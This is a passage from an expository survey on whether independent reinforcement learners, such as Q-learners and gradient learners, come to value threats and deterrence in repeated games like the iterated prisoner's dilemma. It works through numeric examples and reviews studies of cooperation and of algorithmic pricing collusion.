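Let both follow their own direct parts at equal speed, in very small steps. Then $p$ falls at the rate $q$, and $q$ changes at the rate $2-4p$. The quantity

$$2p - 2p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

stays constant throughout. Its rate of change is $(2-4p)(-q) + q(2-4p)$, which is zero. One can therefore work out where the two will end up from where they start. The threat survives if $q$ reaches zero while $p$ is still at least 0.5, and this happens if $p$ starts at $0.5 + q/2$ or higher.

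If B starts by transgressing half the time, A has to start by punishing at least three quarters of the time:

| A's starting $p$ | What happens from $q = 0.5$ | A's final return per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B stops transgressing; $p$ ends near 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.75 | $q$ approaches 0 and $p$ approaches 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | $q$ dips to 0.46, then rises to 1; $p$ falls to 0 | −5 |

When $p$ starts at 0.6, A's threat works at first, and B transgresses a little less. But A learns to avoid punishing more quickly than B learns to avoid transgressing. Once $p$ falls below 0.5, transgressing again gives B a higher expected reward than refraining, so B does it more often and $p$ falls even faster.

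Whether the threat survives depends as much on the agents' relative learning speeds as on how often A punishes at the start. If B learns four times as fast as A, an initial punishment probability of 0.625 is enough. If A learns four times as fast as B, the threat barely survives even when A starts by punishing every time.

In the successful case, A ends with a threat that deters B, but A does not value the deterrence. Once B stops transgressing, A's gradient in $p$ is zero, so A's update does not favor $p = 0.81$ over $p = 0.3$ or the reverse. The threat remains because B happened to stop before A unlearned it.

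Such a threat is easily lost. Suppose B transgresses by accident in 1% of rounds, as an exploring learner would. With a step size of 0.01, each update lowers $p$ by 0.0001. After about 3,100 updates, $p$ has fallen from 0.81 to 0.5, and B begins to transgress on purpose. A had been deterring B until then, but its updates reflected only an occasional small loss.

### When transgressions become rare

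The influence term in this example favors A in one respect, because it doesn't depend on $q$ and so is as large when B hardly ever transgresses as when B does so constantly. This is because B adjusts its probability directly. Programs usually adjust a quantity that can take any value, so that no update can push a probability below 0 or above 1. For example, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory-one policies by their log-odds, which are $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a probability $q$.

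A small change in B's log-odds changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much. This factor enters the influence term twice, because it scales both the step that B takes and the effect of that step on $q$. With a step size of 1 for B, the influence term is

$$4(5+p)\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

for each unit of $p$, while the cost of punishing is still $q$. If A uses log-odds too, both are multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which does not affect the comparison. At $p=0.6$:

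| B's rate of transgression | Cost of punishing | Influence term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The cost and the influence term are about equal when B transgresses 5% of the time. Below that rate, the cost is larger, and even an agent that follows the full derivative will let its threat weaken. B can learn from punishment only when it transgresses, so it learns little from punishment when it seldom transgresses. If $p$ then falls below 0.5, B's transgression rate begins to climb. Once that rate passes 5% again, the influence term strengthens the threat. A larger step size for B lowers this threshold, to about 0.45% at a step size of 10.

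Using log-odds also changes the outcome for two independent learners. B's rate now approaches zero without reaching it, so A still loses reward on the occasional punishment and $p$ keeps falling. In the limit of small steps, A loses the threat from every starting point, but the time this takes varies enormously. From $p=0.75$ and $q=0.5$, B's rate falls to 14% before rising again. From $p=0.9$ instead, it falls to about two in a million and starts rising only after roughly a million updates with a step size of 1, so the threat would look stable in an experiment that stopped before then.

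### Where a Q-learner books the benefit

The same omission appears in a Q-learner's table, although a Q-learner has no gradient to split in two. Suppose A has one entry for punishing a transgression and one for letting it pass, the discount factor is 0.9, and B transgresses half the time whatever A does. A then expects to lose 2.5 a round to transgressions, a discounted total of 25 from the start of the next round onwards. Discounting that total by one more round makes the entry for letting a transgression pass −22.5. The entry for punishing is −23.5 because A loses another 1 by punishing.

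When A punishes, each player updates one entry. A updates its entry for punishing after a transgression, and B updates its entry for transgressing. Suppose B's entry for transgressing is 0.5, its entry for refraining is 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ignoring B's later rounds, a punished transgression gives B −2, so three in a row lower the entry for transgressing to 0.25, then 0.025, then −0.18, and B now prefers to refrain. A has lost 3 in reward by punishing and has changed B's policy.

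Suppose that B's rate of transgression consequently falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A now expects to lose 10 from the next round onwards, instead of 25. Given enough visits to both entries, letting a transgression pass will be worth −9 and punishing it −10. Both values have risen by 13.5, so the gap between them is still 1. The table records the benefit of B's new policy as an improvement in the next state, and both actions get the credit because both lead to that state.

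A Q-learner can temporarily misassign the benefit of a fall in B's transgression rate, because it updates only the value of the action it takes. If A was punishing while the rate fell, its entry for punishing will have risen, but its entry for letting transgressions pass may still be near −22.5. A will then keep punishing until it has tried letting them pass about two dozen times, which will take some 2,400 rounds if it explores that option after 5% of transgressions. During that time A behaves as if it valued deterrence, although it would have formed the same preference if B had changed for an unrelated reason.

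Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found a Q-learner whose actions were credited in much this way. The agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. With the discount factor set to zero, only the current reward should count, so the agent should defect. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and to defect just after defecting, when they are lower. Its Q-values therefore mixed the value of each action with the effect of the circumstances in which it usually took that action.

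### Can later rewards teach the agent anyway?

The strongest objection to the argument concerns its fourth step. A derivative can hold B fixed, but A's experience includes the changes in B. If A learns during one long interaction, some of the rewards it receives after a punishment come from rounds in which B has already changed. A policy-gradient learner makes an action more probable when better results than usual follow it, whatever the reason. So if punishments make B behave, A should get better results after it punishes, even without a model of B's learning.

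This is right in principle, and even a small effect can make a punishment worthwhile. Suppose one punishment permanently lowers B's rate of transgression by an amount $d$. At $p=0.6$, A then gains $5.6d$ in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.96, the later rounds have a total weight of 24, so A more than recovers the 1 it loses by punishing if $d$ is more than about 0.7 percentage points.

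A lower discount factor raises that figure quickly. At 0.5, the later rounds have a total weight of 1, and a single punishment would have to lower B's rate by 18 points. At zero, later rounds count for nothing. When Krueger and colleagues trained a plain policy-gradient learner on their prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero, it almost never learned to cooperate. They then added an outer loop, a second learning process that adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over several rounds. With the outer loop, the agent learned to cooperate, though its own updates still counted only the present reward.

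Many learners also trace credit over a limited number of rounds. A learner that credits each punishment with only the next ten rounds, undiscounted, needs a fall of 1.8 points to break even. The one-step Q-learner has the shortest window. It observes only one round after the punishment and estimates the value of later rounds from its table, whose entries mostly date from before B changed.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. Suppose $d$ is one percentage point, B transgresses 20% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.96. The punishment then brings A a net gain of about 0.34. But A's return has a standard deviation of about 7.7, because B's transgressions in the following rounds vary by chance. To detect the gain with reasonable confidence, A would have to compare roughly 4,000 punished transgressions with 4,000 unpunished ones. But 20 punishments, each lowering B's rate by one point, would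 bring that rate to zero long before A had enough data.

Learners can fail to trace such effects even when their partners don't learn. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents give gifts that reduce their own payoff, recipients spread gossip about the givers, and an agent's reputation affects what it later receives. The other agents followed fixed rules, so the learner only had to discover how they reacted. Standard methods that rely on sampled returns treated everyone alike wherever the task required them to discriminate. A method that followed the effect of each action through fitted models of the other agents reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the long chain between an action and its reward, which sampling treats as noise. The chain would have been longer if the other agents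 had also been learning.

In much of the research, the objection doesn't arise, because the partner never changes during the period over which an agent assigns credit. Both agents play an episode with fixed policies, update, and play again. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an independent learner then credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Any benefit from the partner's update arrives in the next episode, and the learner credits it to the actions it takes in that episode. This holds however patient the learner is and however many samples it collects. If the partner also learns from a large batch of games at once, any one punishment barely affects its update.

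Changing partners can have the same effect as separating episodes. Krueger and colleagues rotated their learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. However, cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent outer updates. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

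In a large population with random matching, ignoring one's influence on opponents is close to optimal, provided the population is large enough given how patient the players are. Fudenberg and Levine (2007) note in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* that a player in such a population will probably not meet the same opponent again, or anyone who has met that opponent, for a long time.

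An experiment with people fits this. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report that pairs who played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma together cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds. When groups of four swapped partners at random after every round, the figure was 15%. Simple learning models that ignore a player's effect on others predict that cooperation will decline, which is wrong for the fixed pairs but much more accurate for the groups that swapped partners. However, people in fixed pairs may have been reacting to each other's last move, and the experiment does not separate this from learning.

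The objection succeeds when the partner adapts within the period over which the agent counts its rewards, and when the agent can meet the same situation many times. Weis and colleagues created these conditions in the experiment where independent learners came to cooperate. Because the agents faced many different partners, they learned to identify each partner and adjust their play within an episode's 100 rounds. An agent's early behaviour could therefore change what its partner did later in the episode, and ordinary independent updates reinforced behaviour that did this. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the outset whom they were facing, the agents had no need to adapt during the episode, and they fell back into mutual defection.

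This adaptation is a reaction in the sense used for tit-for-tat, since the partner's policy parameters don't change during an episode. The partner follows a fixed rule for responding to a long history, and an independent learner can discover that rule. Whether a change in the partner counts as learning or as a reaction thus depends partly on what the agent can observe. Fudenberg and Levine make a related point about Q-learning, where a designer has to choose the state variable. If A's state included B's current rate of transgression, punishing would lead to different states from letting transgressions pass, and the table could give punishing a value that reflects this difference.

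A designer can also count the agent's rewards over a period long enough to include many of the partner's updates. Lee and colleagues train an update rule to raise an agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches, and the partner can learn after each match. They credit each change in the agent's policy with the value of all its later policies in that lifetime. To reduce noise, they calculate these values exactly and compare four lifetimes that start from the same pair of policies. The training never differentiates through the partner's learning, but the resulting agents behave as if they were steering it. These agents are not independent learners, because their training rewards them for what their partners learn.

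## What Q-learners learn in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

A Q-learner can threaten to punish defection only if it remembers something about its partner's past actions. Otherwise, it has to treat a partner who has just defected the same as one who has just cooperated.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied how much history their Q-learners could use and how long they kept exploring. Some learners stored their values in a lookup table and others in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain something from any earlier round. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. With a high enough discount factor, optimal play means cooperating after every outcome, so such a learner has no threat of its own.

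All the learners had more trouble against another learner, which kept changing and had no ready-made policy for encouraging cooperation. Learners with long histories, lookup tables and long exploration did best. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report that the learners with no memory always defected, but then show that memoryless learners can cooperate.

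### Learners without a memory

A memoryless Q-learner stores one value for cooperating and one for defecting. It cannot respond to its partner's last move, so its partner always gets a higher payoff by defecting, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. There is a simple argument that two such learners must end up defecting. Once both stop changing, each faces a fixed environment, and Q-learning finds the best reply to a fixed environment, which here is to defect.

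Waltman and Kaymak found a gap in this argument by studying a simplified case. They set the learning rate to 1, so that each entry is just the last payoff the action brought, and they made exploration very rare. Take payoffs of 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 10 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose both agents are cooperating, with entries of 9 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The 1 dates from some earlier round of mutual defection. Agent A then defects once to explore:

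| Round | Actions | A's entries (C, D) | B's entries (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects, B cooperates | 9, 10 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Both defect | 9, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | A cooperates, B defects | 0, 1 | 0, 10 |
| 4 | Both defect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

One exploratory defection is enough to end cooperation. It resumes only if both agents happen to cooperate in the same round, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 and goes back to defecting.

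Which of these happens more often depends on how the agents explore. With a fixed exploration probability $\epsilon$, one exploratory move is far more common than two at once. The agents then defect almost all the time, whatever the payoffs. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent is less likely to try an action the further its value lies below the best one. The probability is roughly $e^{-\text{gap}/T}$, where $T$ is a small number called the temperature. Cooperation ends when one agent makes a move across a gap of 8, which has a probability of about $e^{-8/T}$. Mutual defection ends when two agents each make a move across a gap of 1, which has a probability of about $e^{-2/T}$ and is much more likely. The agents therefore cooperate almost all the time. In general, as $T$ approaches zero, they cooperate if

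$$r_{CC}-r_{DD} > 2\,(r_{DD}-r_{CD})$$

and defect if the inequality points the other way. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so they defect.

Waltman and Kaymak also simulated learners with lower learning rates, whose exploration faded over 500,000 rounds. With the payoffs above, at least 48 of 50 Boltzmann pairs ended up cooperating at every learning rate from 0.05 to 1. Of the pairs that explored with probability $\epsilon$, 48 ended up cooperating at a learning rate of 0.05, 30 at 0.2, one at 0.5 and none at 1.

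Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how slow learning can sustain cooperation of this kind. While both agents cooperate, each learns through exploration that defecting yields a high reward. One agent switches, the other soon follows, and mutual defection lowers their estimates of the value of defecting. They rarely try cooperating during this period, so their estimates of its value stay near what they were when both cooperated. Cooperating soon has the higher estimated value, and both agents return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents explore independently but their estimates move together.

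Neither agent has a policy of answering defection with defection, although an observer might take this for deterrence because an agent that defects soon finds its partner defecting too. The partner defects because cooperating has just given it a low payoff, and it would do the same whatever had caused the low payoff. The agents return to cooperation because their estimates of its value are outdated. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cycles disappear if the agents update the values of both actions at the same speed, for example because they can see what payoff the other action would have given. Better information removes this kind of cooperation, but it would not weaken the deterrent effect of a real threat.

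### Which policies can last

A Q-learner with a memory of one round can defect after CD while cooperating after CC. It chooses one of two actions in each of four states, so it has sixteen possible policies. When both players use the same policy, only three of the sixteen can be fixed points: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues take this result from Usui and Ueda. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift can be fixed points only if the discount factor is high enough.

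A policy is a fixed point if it is the best reply according to the values learned while both players follow it. Each action it prescribes, including D after CD, must therefore have a higher value than the alternative against the partner's current policy. So a fixed point cannot contain a threat that would lower the player's return if carried out, however well the threat deters defection.

Tit-for-tat fails because the learner does not value the deterrent effect of retaliating. With the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, forgiving a tit-for-tat partner is worth 0.92 more than retaliating, so a learner with accurate values cooperates after its partner defects on it. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift survive because a partner playing either strategy would defect again in that situation, which makes defecting the learner's better response.

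### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

The list of fixed points doesn't show which one the learners will reach. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners in self-play, where a single Q-table chooses both players' actions, can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. In their experiments, a player gets 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3.8 for defecting alone and 1.8 for cooperating alone, and the discount factor is 0.6.

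The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration at all. Suppose the last outcome was DD, and the table starts with these values:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After DD | 6 | 6.8 |
| After CC | 7 | 7.5 |

After CD and DC, too, the entry for defecting is higher. The agents then go through three phases:

1. Both defect. The value of defecting after DD falls from 6.8 towards 5, which is the return from defecting forever. When it drops below 6, the agents start cooperating after DD.
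2. Both now cooperate after DD and defect after CC, so they alternate between the two. The value of defecting after CC falls from 7.5 towards 6.5. When it drops below 7, they start cooperating after CC as well.
3. Both cooperate in every round, and the value of cooperating after CC rises from 7 towards 9.

The path depends on optimistic starting values. Against a partner who always defects, the true value of cooperating after DD is only 4.8. If the table had started at 4.8 instead of 6, the agents would have defected forever, because the value of defecting never falls below 5. With these payoffs, the theorem requires the value of cooperating to start between 5 and 6.5 after DD, and between 6.5 and 9 after CC. In practice, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner on random play. Random players do not punish defection, so the learner comes to prefer it in every state. But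 they cooperate half the time, so the learner's values are well above those of mutual defection.

The threat in the final policy does not affect any of this. Because both players choose their actions from the same table and neither explores, they always do the same thing and never reach CD or DC. The D in those states was in the table from the start.

If the agents did reach CD, however, experience would confirm that D is the better response. With these payoffs, punishing a partner who plays win-stay, lose-shift is worth 1.16 more than forgiving. The threat of punishment also deters defection, since a player who defects once from CC loses 0.76.

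A second theorem covers agents that explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability arbitrarily close to 1. "Cooperative" here includes the policy of the second phase, in which the agents cooperate only half the time, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the experiments, small values of both rates made cooperation more likely, and none of the 100 runs at an exploration rate of 0.2 reached cooperation. Exploration at that rate cuts the advantage of cooperating after CC from 0.76 to about 0.12.

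Bertrand and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They trained a small network against a random player and then against itself, reducing the exploration rate from 0.5 to 0.01. The listed discount factor was 0.8. In five runs the agents again went from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different path. They first learned to cooperate after CD, and later after DD and CC too. They started defecting after CD only after about 6,000 iterations. These agents did learn to punish from experience, as one would expect when punishing increases the agent's own return.

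Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their result is self-play. Their proof relies on it because, in self-play, when an agent starts cooperating after DD, its partner always does too. If the partner had its own table and switched a few rounds later, the agent would cooperate alone, get 1.8 and might well switch back. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Those agents kept moving between policies but spent most of their time in win-stay, lose-shift.

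### Learners with separate tables, compared with people

Kasberger and colleagues gave each Q-learner its own Q-table and compared the results with those of people playing the same games. The reward was 50 for defecting alone, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. They created twelve games by combining three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95), and trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners on each game. The agents chose at random at first and explored less over time. Training stopped once neither agent's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The human data for eight games came from earlier experiments, and 240 new participants played the other four.

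The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, with Q-learners before the slash and people after it. The threshold is the discount factor above which win-stay, lose-shift deters defection.

| Reward | Threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 19 | 9 / 36 | 38 / 52 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 60 | 39 / 80 | 55 / 83 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 3 / 45 | 31 / 68 | 66 / 89 | 60 / 88 |

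People cooperated more in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

The threshold poorly predicts where these Q-learners cooperated. At a reward of 32, win-stay, lose-shift cannot deter defection at any discount factor, yet the Q-learners cooperated 38% of the time at a discount factor of 0.95, and a tenth of them ended with that policy. At a reward of 40, it deters defection from 0.67 upwards, but they hardly cooperated at 0.75. At a reward of 48, it deters defection at all four discount factors, but they cooperated only 3% of the time at 0.5. Grim trigger has lower thresholds (0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three rewards), so a cooperative fixed point exists in eleven of the twelve games, but in several of these the learners never found one.

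The fit improved when the learners explored more. With fifty times as many random visits to each table entry, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.95 fell to about 8% for a reward of 32 and rose to about 85% for 40 and 91% for 48. The Q-learners now cooperated more than people did at rewards of 40 and 48. Win-stay, lose-shift became the most common policy in the games with high rewards and high discount factors. At a reward of 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, 92% of agents always defected. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they count win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium there, but a threshold of 2.57 rules that out.

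Starting values mattered much less than they did in self-play. Kasberger and colleagues tried six kinds, from very pessimistic to very optimistic, and found the same main policies each time, with cooperation rising by up to about 15 points. This is probably because each agent makes around 1,900 random choices early in training, which overwrite most of the starting values in its table.

### Which punishments pay

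People and Q-learners also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with a discount factor of at least 0.9 and a reward of at least 40, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95% of the policies people used. The Q-learners used win-stay, lose-shift, some tit-for-tat, and a policy that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Kasberger and colleagues call this last policy win-shift, lose-shift, and had not seen it described before.

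The table shows, for each policy, whether punishing gives a player a higher return than not punishing when the partner uses the same policy. It uses a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, and assumes that the player plays optimally afterwards.

| Policy of both players | Share of Q-learners | Gain from punishing after CD | Partner's loss from defecting once from CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 13 | None |
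| Tit-for-tat | 19% | −16.6 | 16.6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18% | 27.3 | 4.3 |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 9% | 25.2 | None |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 13 | 275 |

Another 13% of the Q-learners always cooperated, and the rest used other policies.

Win-shift, lose-shift is the policy of the second phase in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Two agents who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64% of the Q-learners got stuck at this stage, which is why they cooperated less than at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with this policy defects after CD, which earns a higher return than cooperating, but it also defects after CC. Because it defects next whether or not its partner just defected, its defection after CD does not act as a threat.

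It is not a fixed point either. After DD, when the partner is about to cooperate, defecting brings 50 instead of the reward, and a round of mutual defection follows either way. Kasberger and colleagues explain its appearance much as Bertrand and colleagues do. When two agents are stuck in mutual defection, the value they assign to defecting falls until both try cooperating at about the same time. The reward then reinforces the change, and exploration stops before they learn that they could do better.

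### Tit-for-tat

The learners that ended with tit-for-tat are hard to explain. Tit-for-tat deters defection, but a single retaliation lowers the retaliator's payoff by 16.6, as the table shows. If independent learners drop punishments that lower their own payoff, almost a fifth of them should not have ended with tit-for-tat.

Part of the answer lies in how Kasberger and colleagues classified the policies. They read each policy from the four states in the table and ignored the opening move, so "tit-for-tat" includes a version that opens with defection. Two players who use that version defect forever. A second estimate, based on how the agents actually played after some forced errors, separated the two. It gave about 14% for ordinary tit-for-tat and 12% for the version that opens with defection. (Some of the latter had counted as "other" before.)

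The shares also describe individual agents, not pairs. A tit-for-tat agent may have a partner with a different policy, in which case defecting after CD may well benefit it. It gains 13 against a partner who always defects and 27.3 against one playing win-stay, lose-shift. It gains 10 even against a partner who always cooperates, because that partner never retaliates.

The remaining agents would lose by retaliating, such as those whose partner also plays tit-for-tat. They most likely keep retaliation in their policies because they stopped testing it. Early in training, both agents choose mostly at random, so neither responds to what the other does, and defecting is worth 11.5 more than cooperating in every state. Each agent therefore learns to prefer D after CD. To unlearn this, it has to reach CD repeatedly while its partner is playing tit-for-tat. But exploration fades so fast that, from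 round 30,000 onwards, an agent can expect to make only about 0.0003 more exploratory moves. If the pair is cooperating by then, neither will see CD again. Their policies can then stay unchanged for 100 million rounds, even though their estimates of the value of retaliating may be badly wrong.

Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5% or more throughout training so that the agents would keep visiting every state. In the games with the highest rewards and discount factors, tit-for-tat and win-shift, lose-shift became less common, while always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. We would expect tit-for-tat to decline if its retaliation had survived because the agents had tested it too little. Always cooperate is the best reply to tit-for-tat, so some of these agents may have learned to stop retaliating. But a partner can exploit always cooperate, so it isn't a fixed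 point either, and its rise shows that continued exploration does not leave only stable policies.

Tit-for-tat persisted when the agents explored more at the start and then stopped as before. In the games with high rewards and discount factors, its share stayed between 5 and 15% however slowly exploration faded. With a memory of two or three rounds, tit-for-tat and its variants became even more common. These results fit the explanation only if the outcome depends on whether the agents keep testing their threats after they have begun to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites's experiment also suggests this, because learners who kept facing a fixed tit-for-tat player learned the best reply to it.

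Even if some of these threats deterred a partner during training, the agents would not have kept them for that reason, since the values of punishing and forgiving both rise when the partner behaves better. The agents played tit-for-tat because of what they had learned about a partner who chose at random, and later experience did not correct it.

### Changing partners

In most human experiments, participants play one repeated game with a partner and then move on to someone else. Kasberger and colleagues applied this design to groups of ten Q-learners. Cooperation fell below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and agents that did cooperate mostly used grim trigger, which fixed pairs had almost never used. When the same two agents played a series of separate games with each other, the results stayed close to the original ones,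 so the change came from mixing partners, not restarting the game. Training also took longer in the larger groups, which Kasberger and colleagues say may account for some of the difference.

It makes sense that grim trigger survives in such a group. After CD, the agent's partner is probably either a grim-trigger player or one who always defects. Either will defect next, so the agent gains 13 by punishing. This makes punishing worthwhile even if it has no lasting influence on the partner.

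### Why both results hold

Papers on learning-aware agents often start from the observation that independent learners defect, while Bertrand and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners can cooperate. These claims are compatible because they concern different learners in different games.

The two games have different payoffs. In the game of Foerster and colleagues, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is 1, so the policy never deters defection and is not a fixed point. In the game of Bertrand and colleagues, the threshold is only 0.125.

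Payoffs cannot fully explain this difference, though. By the same threshold, the game Foerster and colleagues used lies between the games with rewards of 40 and 32 that Kasberger and colleagues tested. At a discount factor of 0.95, separate Q-learners cooperated 55% of the time in the first of those two games and 38% in the second, while the gradient learners in Foerster and colleagues' game averaged close to the payoff of permanent mutual defection.

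The theorem also assumes favourable starting values and a shared table. It shows that some tables lead to cooperation in self-play if learning is slow enough and exploration rare enough. It is not contradicted if two separate learners fail to cooperate from random starting values.

Finally, Q-learners and gradient learners treat untried actions differently. A Q-learner does not update the values of actions it isn't taking, even when those values are outdated. An old, high value for cooperating lets agents escape from mutual defection, both in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues and in the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. A gradient learner keeps no separate value for each action. Once its partner defects in every state, defecting also gives it the higher expected return.

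## Whether pricing algorithms learn to deter undercutting

Firms that sell similar products face much the same problem as players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can raise its own profit by undercutting the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported that independent Q-learners settle on high prices and respond to undercutting with a price war. This result is the best-known apparent counterexample to the claim that independent learners cannot value deterrence.

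### High prices and price wars

In the main experiment, two firms set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to produce. At price $p_i$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

and earns $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each product. At a shared price of 1.78, each firm earns 0.323, but either could earn 0.355 for one period by cutting its price to about 1.6.

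Each learner chose among 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The learners priced at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended once neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

Calvano and colleagues put profits on a scale from 0% for the one-shot equilibrium to 100% for monopoly. Average profits were between 70 and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration speed they tried. For the one combination they studied in detail, the average across 1,000 sessions was 85%.

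To find out why the firms didn't undercut each other, the researchers waited until a session had settled and then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. After that, both firms followed their learned policies. If the price had been 1.78, the other firm cut its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

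In about half the sessions, the two policies were best replies to each other in the states that the pair visited. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best reply in those states was 0.2%. Subgame perfection requires best replies in all 225 states. The policies very rarely met that standard, but their average loss across all states was still below 2%.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in other markets. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Timo Klein in which Q-learners took turns changing their prices. They learned Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) used a simpler market with six prices, where customers always buy from the cheapest firm. Its Q-learners also punished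 price cuts, and the most successful learned win-stay, lose-shift.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

A firm may keep its price high because it expects retaliation, or because it has failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious.

They were responding to work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, whose Q-learners set prices far above cost even when they had no memory or maximized only current profit. Retaliation cannot explain either result, because a firm needs memory to retaliate and must give some weight to future profit to be deterred. Asker and his co-authors had started their learners with very high estimates of the value of every price. Such a learner explores by dropping a price when the profit falls short of the estimate and moving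 to another that it still overestimates. Prices fell when the learners updated their estimates for all prices at once, using calculations of what each price would have earned.

Calvano and colleagues compared this method of exploring with random exploration. In their 2023 simulations, the two products were identical, each unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. They again used 15 prices, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With high starting values, learners charged high prices even if they had no memory or a discount factor close to zero. Without a memory, learners that explored at random charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a memory of one period, they still priced competitively at low discount factors but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit at high ones. Only the learners with both a memory and a high discount factor punished forced price cuts.

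This is good evidence that retaliation helps keep prices high among learners that explore at random, since their prices rise only where retaliation is possible and the learners are patient enough for it to matter. High prices alone would be much weaker evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that prices can approach the monopoly level when neither firm makes a threat. In their model, one firm uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price would have. For prices to get that high, the other firm only has to earn at least as much as it would by pricing at random, which it can do with a policy that ignores its rival's prices.

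### Objections to the punishment account

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then has only 16 possible policies, so they could check every pair. The only equilibria were the three fixed points already familiar from that game: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. In 1,000 runs, 41% of pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with grim trigger, while 53% ended with policies that were not in equilibrium at all. Yet both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from pairs without a collusive equilibrium.

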